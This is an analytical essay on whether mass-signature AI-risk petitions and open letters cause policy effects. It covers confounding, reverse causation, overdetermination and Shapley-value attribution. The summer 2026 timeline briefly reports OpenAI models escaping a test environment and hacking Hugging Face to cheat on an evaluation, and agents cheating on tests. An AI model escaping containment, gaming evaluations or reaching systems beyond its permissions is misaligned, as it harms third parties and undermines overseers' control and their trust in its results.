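# Measuring the impact of mass-signature AI risk campaigns

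## The campaigns and the effects claimed for them

Since 2023, several non-profit organizations have gathered signatures for public statements that warn about advanced artificial intelligence or call for limits on building it. The number of signatures ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Organizers credit these statements with news coverage, parliamentary hearings, shifts in public opinion and draft laws. These causal claims are hard to check because so much else happened in AI during the same years.

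A petition is a written request, signed by its supporters, to someone with the power to grant it. An open letter has a stated recipient but is published, often mainly to reach the public. Online, these two old forms have nearly merged. An organization posts a short text, adds a form and counts the names. A mass-signature campaign is an open letter, statement or petition that anyone may sign and whose organizers cite the number of names as evidence of support. Some of the best-known AI texts fit this definition only loosely.

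### The two texts of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), was the first of these campaigns to draw wide attention. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, for at least six months. FLI, a non-profit founded in 2014, tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. During the pause, the labs and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols. FLI also recommended a longer list of measures to policymakers, including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, and liability for harm.

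That demand is unusually specific, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) soon had to explain it. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), posted on 31 March, FLI wrote that other research and products already on the market could continue. It suggested that a cap on the computation used in a training run could define "more powerful", and conceded that not every signatory agreed with the whole letter.

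The Future of Life Institute (FLI) page dates the letter 22 March 2023, but the news broke a week later. Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune on 29 March that it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. The sign-up form stayed open to anyone, and the count on FLI's site has since reached 31,810. FLI had used the format for years, and its *FLI Open Letters* page lists an older letter from AI and robotics researchers about autonomous weapons that has more names, 34,378.

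The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, took nearly the opposite approach two months later. Its text is a single sentence of 22 words that names no addressee, deadline or policy. The signatories agree only that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" deserves the priority the world gives to pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS announced the statement on 30 May in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* reported over 350 signatories, and TheWrap's *AI Leaders Warn* noted that people could still sign after the launch.

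The Center for AI Safety did not rely on the number of signatories to give its *Statement on AI Risk* weight. The statement's web page sorts them into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", which leaves no obvious place for an ordinary member of the public. The statement carried weight because its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI; the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and Ted Lieu, a sitting US congressman. The extinction statement is therefore a borderline case of a mass-signature campaign. It is included here because later campaigns quote it and because its stated purpose has become the standard justification for such campaigns.

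CAIS wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement could remove the difficulty by creating "common knowledge". Many people may hold a worry privately while each supposes that the others would laugh at it. The worry becomes common knowledge once everyone knows that the others share it, and knows that they know. Political writers use a similar idea, the Overton window, named after the policy analyst Joseph Overton. It is the range of opinions that people can voice in public without others dismissing them as extreme. A campaign that aims to move the window can achieve its aim without winning a single law, which makes its success much harder to observe than a six-month pause would have been.

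### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

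FLI's site dates that release 27 March 2026 and lists the statement among its open letters under 22 September 2025. Neither is the launch date, and others could repeat the release's wrong year. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) ran on 22 October 2025, and any comparison of opinion or news coverage before and after the statement has to use that date.

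The first signatories were a deliberately unlikely mix: Hinton and Bengio, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The heads of the large AI companies did not sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI had signed the extinction statement and Musk the pause letter, but Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* found neither on the new list.

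The meaning of a signature is less clear than the two conditions suggest. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, said in FLI's release that the statement was not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Others read the word "prohibition" literally. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the main objection, from the policy writer Dean Ball and others, was that FLI had not explained how a moratorium would work and that implementing one would be very hard. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus gives people a reason to work out the details.

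The statement grew from roughly 800 signatories at launch to more than 50,000 within weeks, according to the same CAIS newsletter. Later totals published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) conflict. Its list of open letters showed 134,015 signatories in both June and early August 2026, while the statement's own site showed 71,390 in late July. The smaller total included 5,000 from a parallel petition by Ekō, an online campaigning group, which is far too few to explain a gap of more than 62,000. Until FLI reconciles the two figures, "more than 70,000" is the safer description. How organizers check signatures also affects every total in this section.

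### ControlAI and the campaigns of 2026

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, allows only lawmakers to sign its *Campaign Statement*. Signatories endorse the view that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and ask the UK government to deliver its promised binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI asks members of the public to write to their MP instead, using its online tools.

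ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024 without any existing contacts. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026), an assessment by members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI. That is about 8.9% of all UK parliamentarians. No one can calculate a comparable percentage for FLI's lists, because almost anyone with an email address can sign them. By August 2026 ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* page listed "125+" UK lawmakers and more than 30 Canadian ones. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, as leading the effort.

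ControlAI wants a prohibition on superintelligence, but the text that its British supporters among lawmakers signed calls for regulation. The number of signatories therefore doesn't measure support for a ban.

Newer campaigns have returned to collecting mass signatures, with bigger audiences. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* pledge calls for a global slowdown through international agreements, and YouTube creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them are recruiting for it. CAIS has promised to deliver the names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn of 2026. Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) has a target of one million signatures. Most petitions never get near such numbers. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, which one user started on Resistbot in September 2026, had 645 signatures against a goal of 1,000. Any judgement about whether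 such campaigns work should account for all of them, not only the few that people remember.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is prominent but useful mainly as a contrast to mass-signature campaigns, because the public could not sign it. All 1,171 signatories are employees of leading AI companies. Any influence it has comes from their position inside the industry, so it is not evidence of what mass signatures do.

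### What organizers say follows from a signature

Evaluators of advocacy separate outputs, which a campaign produces itself (such as signatures, messages or briefings), from outcomes, which are changes in what other people think or do. Organizers report both, often in the same paragraph, and the table sorts the main claims into these two categories.

| Effect | Example from an organizer or ally | Kind |
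| --- | --- | --- |
| News coverage | Future of Life Institute: "intense media coverage" within days of the pause letter | Outcome, since editors decide |
| Wider debate | Center for AI Safety: the extinction statement is meant to "open up discussion" | Outcome |
| Movement in polls | Center for AI Safety: the breadth of the 2025 signatories shows that opinions are changing, and a poll confirms it | Outcome |
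| Growth of mailing lists | lgonza: ControlAI has a list of more than 200,000 people | Output |
| Hearings and debates | ControlAI: two House of Lords debates and a series of Canadian hearings | Outcome |
| Laws | lgonza: an amendment to a UK cyber security bill, with ControlAI's input into the drafting | Outcome, if Parliament passes it |
| Company behaviour | Future of Life Institute: the hope that labs would stop racing and coordinate | Outcome |

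The claims differ a good deal in strength. An organizer can verify that a mailing list has 200,000 addresses by counting them. The claim that public opinion is changing is weaker, even before asking what caused the change. CAIS cited one survey, released with the statement, in which about two in three American adults opposed building superintelligence at least until someone proves it safe. A single survey can't show that opinion is changing, which takes at least two with comparable questions.

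The organizers mostly expressed a hope that the campaigns would change company behaviour, and the later record is hard to interpret. Altman signed in 2023 but not in 2025. By the autumn of 2026, Team Human was telling its visitors that the heads of all four leading AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown. Perhaps three years of letters helped make this easier for them to say, but their companies' models had also become far more capable by then, which was reason enough to worry without any letter.

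### Which demands governments and companies have met

The campaigns' explicit demands have not been met so far. The labs did not pause after the 2023 letter but went on training larger models, and no government imposed the moratorium that FLI had proposed as a fallback. More than three years later, *Pacing the Frontier*, written by AI employees, said that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development. No prohibition of superintelligence is in force either. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and the small Resistbot petition sought co-sponsors for it. CAIS's extinction statement cannot fail in this way because it made no specific demand.

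Campaigns can have an effect even if their demands aren't met. FLI wrote in March 2023 that its proposals would take longer than six months and that the letter could help "channel the political will" for them. An organizer can ask for a pause, expect to be refused and still want the debate that follows. But any unsuccessful campaign could claim to have influenced the debate, so the claim needs evidence that the debate went differently because of the letter.

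### Who needs to know

Donors have the most direct interest in these claims. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) listed the year's debates, hearings and messages to lawmakers and ended by appealing to potential funders. lgonza concluded that funding ControlAI's work with lawmakers is probably among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. lgonza also disclosed that some ControlAI staff had founded the group that made the assessment, and that ControlAI had the opportunity to comment on the draft before publication. If the House of Lords would have debated superintelligence anyway, donations to ControlAI achieved much less than the report suggests.

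Organizers face the same uncertainty when they plan. A small staff can spend a month briefing legislators, recruiting YouTube creators or building a contact list, but organizers can't tell from the public totals which of these worked.

Ekō tells potential signatories that a million of them would amount to "a powerful public mandate". How much attention the signatures deserve from a legislator depends on how many signatories live in the district and whether the issue would change how they vote. Team Human collects postcodes so that it can send each signature to the right representative, which shows how many signatories are constituents but not whether they would vote differently.

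From the beginning, some critics have argued that these letters feed hype about AI and draw attention away from existing harms, such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers. FLI thought both complaints common enough to answer in its 2023 FAQ. A letter can divert attention only if people heed it, so these critics, like the organizers, are assuming that the campaigns changed what people talk about. They seldom say so, but their claim needs the same evidence.

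## Why one petition's effect is hard to isolate

### The outcome nobody can observe

A campaign's effect is the outcome with the campaign minus the outcome without it, which statisticians write as Y(1) − Y(0). As an invented example, suppose British newspapers printed 500 articles on AI risk in April 2023, the month after the pause letter, and would have printed 420 without the letter. The letter's effect on that outcome would be 80 articles.

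An analyst can use a newspaper archive to count Y(1), the outcome with the campaign, but can't observe the counterfactual Y(0), the outcome had the campaign not taken place, because April 2023 happened only once and the letter was part of it. Y(0) has to be estimated from a stand-in, such as an earlier month, another country or a similar issue, and the estimate is only as good as the resemblance. Doctors face the same problem with a single patient, who can't both take a drug and go without it, so they compare several hundred treated patients with several hundred untreated ones. A global letter has no such untreated group, because there is only one world to observe.

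The size of an effect also depends on when one measures it. Suppose a Senate committee would have held a hearing on AI in September, and a letter persuades its chair to hold it in May. The letter's effect is one additional hearing if we count at the end of May, but zero if we count at the end of the year. A few months may matter a lot when a technology moves this fast, but bringing a hearing forward is different from securing one that would not otherwise have happened.

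A petition's effect can also be negative. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes the senior Democrat on one congressional committee, who said that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually damage their credibility. If enough legislators react that way, a warning could make a bill less likely.

### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

The timing of events in early 2023 suggests that the campaigns had an effect but does not establish it. A letter appeared in March, and within seven weeks senators were questioning the head of OpenAI under oath.

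| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 104 |
| 29 March 2023 | The pause letter becomes public | 15 |
| 16 May 2023 | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on rules for AI | 48 |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement | 14 |

A confounder is another event that could have produced both the campaign and the effect credited to it, and the release of GPT-4 fits that description closely. The Future of Life Institute's open letter defined its demand by reference to GPT-4, and its footnotes cite OpenAI's technical report on the model and a paper on early experiments with it. This letter would not have existed without GPT-4, though some other letter might have. Reporters also covered the two together. Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put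 the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, counted more than 1,200 signatories on 30 March and explained in the same sentence that OpenAI had just released GPT-4.

The official transcript of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), has opening statements from three senators, none of whom mentioned the pause letter in them. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said they couldn't have held the hearing a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". The chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a cloned version of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He said the public had been fascinated with such tools for several months, and that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, also emphasized Congress's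 poor record with new technology.

That is some evidence that the products mattered more than the petition, but it isn't conclusive, since the widely reported letter may have helped bring AI to public attention. The ten documents that Blumenthal added to the record include a Future of Life Institute memorandum dated 15 May, the day before the hearing, so the letter's organizers had probably reached the committee by then. But the record also includes letters dated before the hearing from a computing society, an AI company and a member of Alphabet's workers' union, so a mass petition wasn't necessary to get a document into the record.

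The extinction statement is an easier case because it came out two weeks after the hearing. It can't have caused the hearing unless senators heard about it while the Center for AI Safety was still collecting signatures. The hearing may have helped the statement instead. Altman testified on 16 May and signed the statement, and a Senate hearing on AI's dangers probably made it easier for reporters to treat a sentence about extinction as news.

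### Summer 2026

Three years later, far more was going on at once.

- 7 April: Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this pushed the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper.
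- 4 June: Anthropic became the first leading lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development.
- June: Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities.
- 21 July: OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, reported that the models did it to cheat on an evaluation.
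- 28 July: Employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*.
- 3 September: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. OpenAI released its model Astra the same day.
- 8 September: Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.
- 12 September: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down.

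The letter of 28 July asked for less than its reputation suggests. The employees wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that this might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that progress, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, later recorded 1,324.

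The employees spoke in July, a ban bill followed 37 days later, and Amodei's call came nine days after that. Each step has a better-documented explanation than the letter's influence, though the timing can make that influence seem plausible.

The press release for the bill from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the escaped OpenAI agents at length, including the messages they sent each other. It also lists the companies' promises to stop, which by its account they didn't keep, but it doesn't mention the employees' letter. Sanders had also called for a pause before; Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described the September demand as a renewed one. State legislators gave the same kind of reason on the same day in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI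 Safety Laws* (2026), which called the reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies a "warning shot".

Amodei's case is more complicated. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had changed his mind over the previous months: the drastic acceleration of AI progress, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident. He did not include a letter among these reasons, but he took the phrase "pacing the frontier" for his title and linked to the employees' letter when he used it in the essay, so the letter supplied at least the vocabulary.

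Amodei had also signed that letter. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) treated his September post as an echo of Anthropic's call in early June, which came 54 days before the letter. Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording. It makes little sense to ask how much the letter influenced the heads of AI companies when one of them signed it and another's company helped to write it. The letter and the later calls are better understood as results of the same worry.

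Matthew Rahtz, a signatory who evaluates AI capabilities at Google, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". If the pace of progress led employees to sign the letter and separately led Amodei to write his essay, the two would appear close together even if neither influenced the other.

Stated reasons are imperfect evidence. A senator attacking "Big Tech oligarchs" has more reason to cite runaway software than to credit a petition signed by many technology executives. The letter's absence from the press release therefore makes it less likely that the letter influenced the bill, but doesn't rule it out.

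Events other than petitions may also have influenced Congress. Solender traced the alarm there to Coxon's post on X, after which dozens of members called for urgent action. Three days after the post, a second former Anthropic employee, Joe Benton, published his reasons for leaving, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). In the same week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab could responsibly go on scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Anyone who credits the July letter with what legislators said in mid-September would need to show that it still had an influence alongside these events.

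### When the bill comes before the petition

Confounding involves a third event. Reverse causation is simpler: the supposed effect produced the supposed cause.

On 30 September 2026, a user named Kelly created the petition *Push for congressional regulation of AI* on Resistbot, a service that sends people's messages to their elected officials. The petition asks Congress to support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar had announced 27 days earlier. It also asks for the AI Kill Switch Act, which already had a bill number, and for a bipartisan committee on AI, which Senator Ruben Gallego had already proposed. The petition had 686 signatories by 5 October.

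The petition names the bill, so the bill clearly prompted the petition. The direction would be much less obvious to an analyst comparing monthly totals of petition signatures about superintelligence with monthly totals of bills and speeches on it. Both would rise in the autumn of 2026, partly because legislators' bills prompted some of the signatures, but the analyst could mistake the whole rise for the effect of public pressure.

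The petition might still help the bill afterwards, for example by attracting a co-sponsor. Because cause and effect can run in both directions over time, the exact dates of a bill's drafting, announcement and introduction matter. These dates are easy to confuse. Sanders's office announced his bill on 3 September, but on 11 September Solender was still quoting him as saying that he would introduce it "soon".

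### Launching into the news

Organizers sensibly launch petitions when people are already paying attention, which makes a petition's effect very hard to separate from the existing trend. If newspaper coverage of AI is growing by 10% a week, any four-week period will contain 46% more articles than the four weeks before it. A letter published between the two periods will seem to have raised coverage by almost half even if it had no effect.

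An event study compares a data series with the level predicted from its earlier trend, so it can account for steady growth of this kind. It can't separate the effects of two events in the same week. A letter about a new model usually has this problem because the model's release prompts the letter.

The employees' letter came out one week after OpenAI disclosed the hack. Collecting more than a thousand names across rival companies takes time, so the drafting may well have begun before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the hack. In that case the hack did not prompt the letter, but the letter's effect would still be hard to separate from the hack's, because readers, reporters and legislators saw the letter in a week when they were already alarmed.

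### Nobody was left out

A drug trial can measure a drug's effect because some patients don't get the drug. The pause letter has no similar comparison group. It was news all over the world within days, and the Future of Life Institute also published it in French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese. The letter, or talk about it, could have reached any sizeable group of legislators, editors or voters, so we can't observe what April 2023 would have been like without it.

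People who never saw the letter are also a poor comparison group. They differ from the people who did, most likely in how much news they read, and so in how much they had heard about ChatGPT. The letter will also have influenced some of them indirectly, through a colleague or a radio presenter, which makes the two groups more alike and the letter's effect look smaller than it was.

### Two matches in dry grass

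If two people drop matches in a dry field at the same moment, and either match alone would have burned it down, then removing just one match would not have saved the field. By the definition at the start of this section, each match had an effect of zero, even though the matches burned the field down.

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when several causes would each have been enough to produce it, and September 2026 may be an example. The Hugging Face hack, a researcher's public resignation and the release of a model that OpenAI's president thought might qualify as artificial general intelligence could each have been enough to get members of Congress talking. If so, they would have started talking without the letter, and also without any one of the other events. Some or all of these events may still have mattered, so asking what would have happened without one of them isn't enough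 to determine its effect.

### The petitions nobody remembers

People who discuss whether AI letters work nearly always discuss the same few, the ones that spread. The Future of Life Institute's list also includes a 2024 open letter, written with The Elders, a group of former statesmen, that asked world leaders to take a longer view of existential threats. It has 2,672 signatures but is seldom discussed.

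Suppose 200 AI petitions have no effect, and in any given fortnight there is a 5% chance that a legislature somewhere holds a notable hearing on AI. A hearing will follow about ten of the petitions within a fortnight of launch by chance. Their organizers will remember it and mention it in their annual reports, while most of the other 190 petitions will be forgotten. Someone who later studies "successful AI petitions" will find those ten and be impressed by how quickly the hearings followed.

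The solution is to count every petition of this kind to find the base rate, which is how often such campaigns are followed by the result in question. The next step is to compare that rate with how often the result occurs without a petition. In the imaginary case both rates are 5%, so the apparent effect disappears.

### Designs that could supply the missing outcome

Social scientists have several ways to estimate a counterfactual. All of them need something that a single worldwide letter rarely provides.

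Difference-in-differences uses a comparison group to estimate how much would have changed anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organization campaigns in one country and legislators' mentions of AI risk there rise from 20 to 60 a month. In a similar country without a campaign, mentions rise from 15 to 40. The second country's rise of 25 estimates how much mentions would have risen in the first country without the campaign, so the campaign's estimated effect is 40 − 25 = 15 extra mentions a month.

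That subtraction assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the campaign, the two countries' figures would have risen by the same amount. An analyst can check whether the figures moved together in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to. The subtraction also requires a country that the campaign did not target. A campaign that moves from parliament to parliament, as ControlAI's has, comes closer to meeting this requirement than the pause letter does. Even then, organizers tend to start with parliaments they expect to be receptive, and those parliaments may have been about to take up the subject anyway.

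Regression discontinuity compares cases just below a cut-off with cases just above it. The UK Parliament, for example, considers petitions on its website for debate once they reach 100,000 signatures. A petition that stalls at 99,000 and one that reaches 101,000 probably have about equally popular causes, but only the second qualifies. Comparing many petitions on either side of the threshold gives a fair estimate of the effect of qualifying for a debate. The method needs a rule that takes effect at the cut-off and many cases close to it. It also fails if organizers just short of the cut-off can push their petitions past it, because petitions with determined organizers would then cluster just above it.

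No institution treats the pause letter's 31,810th name differently from its 30,000th, so an analyst can't use a signature count as a cut-off. An analyst could instead compare the days before and after the launch, but this only works if nothing else changed on the launch date. The Sanders announcement, the state legislators' statement and the release of Astra all happened on 3 September 2026.

Randomized trials are the strongest of these designs. The researcher randomly chooses who receives the campaign, so the two groups differ only by chance. Parts of a petition campaign would suit this well. Resistbot, for example, sells text messages that promote a petition, at $10 for an estimated 160 people or $500 for about 8,420. If an organizer could direct these by congressional district, the researcher could randomly choose which districts got them and compare what the representatives did afterwards.

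Such a trial would measure the effect of the extra messages but miss any effect the petition had through national news, because that news also reached the districts without extra messages. If the news made every representative 5 percentage points more likely to co-sponsor a bill and the messages added 1 more point, the trial would measure an effect of only 1 point.

Randomizing an entire letter is harder. Few organizers would withhold a letter signed by Geoffrey Hinton because of a coin toss, but they might agree to draw its launch date at random from the next eight weeks. The timing would then not depend on the news, though some letters would come out in a slow news week. One letter launched this way would still prove very little, but ten or twenty would begin to provide useful evidence. Nobody seems to have tried this so far.

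### Sharing out the credit

Attribution is the claim that a campaign caused an effect, or a stated share of it. Contribution is the weaker claim that the campaign was one of several causes. Most honest claims about AI letters are contribution claims, even when organizers phrase them as attribution.

A March 2026 press release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes the 2023 pause letter, including its call for governments to impose a moratorium. The same passage quotes Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, all from the preceding few months and all saying that they would like to slow down. Without the letter, the passage would have been a sentence shorter, but the bill would very likely still have been written. Finding a campaign's words in a document is a first step in process tracing, which tests a causal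 claim about one case by looking for the records and steps that should exist if the claim is true.

Saying that a petition contributed to an outcome doesn't show how much it contributed, and any earlier event that touched the subject also counts as a contributor. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, can put numbers on the shares. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for dividing a coalition's winnings among its members. The method adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each one adds. A cause's Shapley value is the average of those amounts.

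In an invented example, a letter and the release of a new model both affect the chance of a hearing. The chance is 0.1 with neither, 0.3 with the letter alone, 0.6 with the release alone, and 0.7 with both.

| Order of arrival | Added by the letter | Added by the release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letter, then release | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.20 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40 |
| Release, then letter | 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.10 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.50 |
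| Average (Shapley value) | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The two shares add up to 0.60, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.7. The method's main attraction is that no credit gets lost or counted twice. A before-and-after comparison that left out the release would give the letter all 0.60, four times its Shapley share.

However, the shares depend on how the analyst divides up the causes. Suppose the analyst lists the release and the news coverage of the release separately, and either one alone would raise the chance of a hearing as much as the two together. The three causes can now be ordered in six ways. The letter comes first in two of them, where it adds 0.20, and later in the other four, where it adds 0.10. Its share drops from 0.15 to about 0.13, although the events are the same. Adding causes also adds probabilities to estimate. For six of the events of summer 2026, an analyst would need 64, one for each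 combination, but only one combination occurred, and it produced a single outcome.

Another problem arises when the causes can only come in one order. The 2023 letter asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it could not have preceded GPT-4, and the top row of the table describes a situation that was impossible for that letter. If only the second order was possible, the letter's share is 0.10.

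That 0.10 is also the figure that matters to a donor. OpenAI had already released GPT-4 by late March 2023, so a donor could only choose whether to fund a letter as well. If the letter cost $50,000 (another invented number), the donor would pay $500,000 per expected additional hearing. The before-and-after comparison would put that cost at about $83,000, overstating the letter's cost-effectiveness sixfold.

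Suppose the hearing took place after both the release and the letter. If the letter never deterred anyone from holding a hearing, the chance that it caused this one, meaning that the hearing would not have happened without the letter, is 0.10 divided by 0.70, or one in seven.

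## What organizers say their campaigns achieved

Most information about the effects of AI petitions comes from their organizers, who know whom they met, who signed and what happened next. Organizers also rely on donors and volunteers who want to hear that the work is succeeding, so the exact wording of their claims matters.

### Looking back on the pause letter

Soon after the pause letter came out, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote in its FAQ of 31 March 2023 that the letter had "added to momentum for action" and gave two examples from the same week. An advocacy group, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy, had asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had called on governments to adopt a global ethical framework for AI. Further down the page, FLI claimed that UNESCO had "leveraged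 our letter" to get its member states to act faster, which can be checked by seeing whether UNESCO's call mentioned the letter. FLI claimed no such link for the complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, which the group had probably begun writing before the letter came out.

Six months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". That can't be literally true, since people had argued about AI risk for decades, and the senators who opened the May 2023 hearing talked about ChatGPT, not the letter. FLI presumably meant that the letter brought the subject to a much larger audience.

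FLI then listed four developments under the words "Since then": the EU had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress held hearings, the White House convened emergency meetings, and polls showed public concern and a preference for slowing down. FLI didn't write that the letter caused any of them, but someone who has just read that the letter started the global conversation will probably assume it did.

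Eight well-known signatories added comments, and most of them described a change of mood. Stuart Russell compared humanity before the letter to someone who answers a warning from aliens with an out-of-office message, and wrote that governments had since come back to the office and read the warning. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticizes the AI industry, wrote that the same six months had brought a lot of talk and plenty of photo opportunities but no new laws, and that no major company had committed to disclosing its training data. Both accounts could be right, since Russell was describing government attention rather than new laws or company commitments.

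FLI's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, went further in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), a Semafor interview published a day after the press release. Tegmark had never expected an immediate pause and felt "overwhelmed by the success of the letter" in bringing about the conversation. Asked about the letter's impact, Tegmark mentioned the Senate hearings, the politicians who suddenly felt comfortable asking questions, and the people from far outside AI who had begun to weigh in, and later added that opinion polls had changed too. Citing these changes as impact implies that the letter caused them, even though Tegmark did not say so explicitly.

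FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, was more careful. The subtitle of his anniversary review in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) credits the letter with having "sparked a global debate", but the review doesn't attribute any policy to it. He listed President Biden's executive order on AI, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed at the first AI Safety Summit, and the EU's AI Act as a flurry of activity amid growing alarm. He also wrote that the letter "represented" a concern already widespread and growing fast. On that account, the concern led to the letter and may also have led to the policies.

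### What ControlAI and PauseAI UK take credit for

ControlAI uses stronger verbs to describe its results. In its *2025 Impact report*, the organization wrote that it had "sparked" two debates in the House of Lords and that its work "led to" a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, posting as Andrea, used "led to" for both the debates and the hearings. In a later funding request, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour wrote that ControlAI had "catalyzed" the debates and that a single staff member in Canada had managed to "spur" the hearings.

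These claims would be easier to check if ControlAI named the peer who requested each debate, gave the date of that peer's first briefing, and published any message in which the idea of a debate came up. Without those details, readers know only that ControlAI briefed peers and that peers then debated the subject.

PauseAI UK, the British branch of a protest movement that wants a global pause on AI development, makes smaller claims. In its first year it ran two conferences for activists. It also helped organize a London march of about 300 people and proposed a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the second debating chamber of the House of Commons. Its most interesting claim is about an open letter to Google DeepMind that more than 60 British politicians signed in August 2025. The letter criticized DeepMind for failing to uphold its safety commitments. DeepMind had not given the UK's AI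 Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. PauseAI UK points out that Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter.

It would be reasonable to look into why Google shared the newer model, since this was one decision by one company and a few people at Google and the institute know the reason. But TIME broke the story in the same week as the letter, so Google faced bad press as well as politicians' signatures, and it may have planned to share the model anyway.

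### Outputs, sequences and causes

Some of these claims describe outputs, some merely place one event after another, and some assert a cause.

| Organizer | Claim | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | UNESCO "leveraged our letter" | Causal |
| Future of Life Institute, September 2023 | The letter "kicked off" the global conversation | Causal |
| Future of Life Institute, September 2023 | EU changes, hearings, White House meetings and polls | Came afterwards |
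| Tegmark, September 2023 | The letter brought about the conversation, and hearings followed | Causal |
| Aguirre, March 2024 | Executive order, Bletchley Declaration, EU AI Act | Came afterwards |
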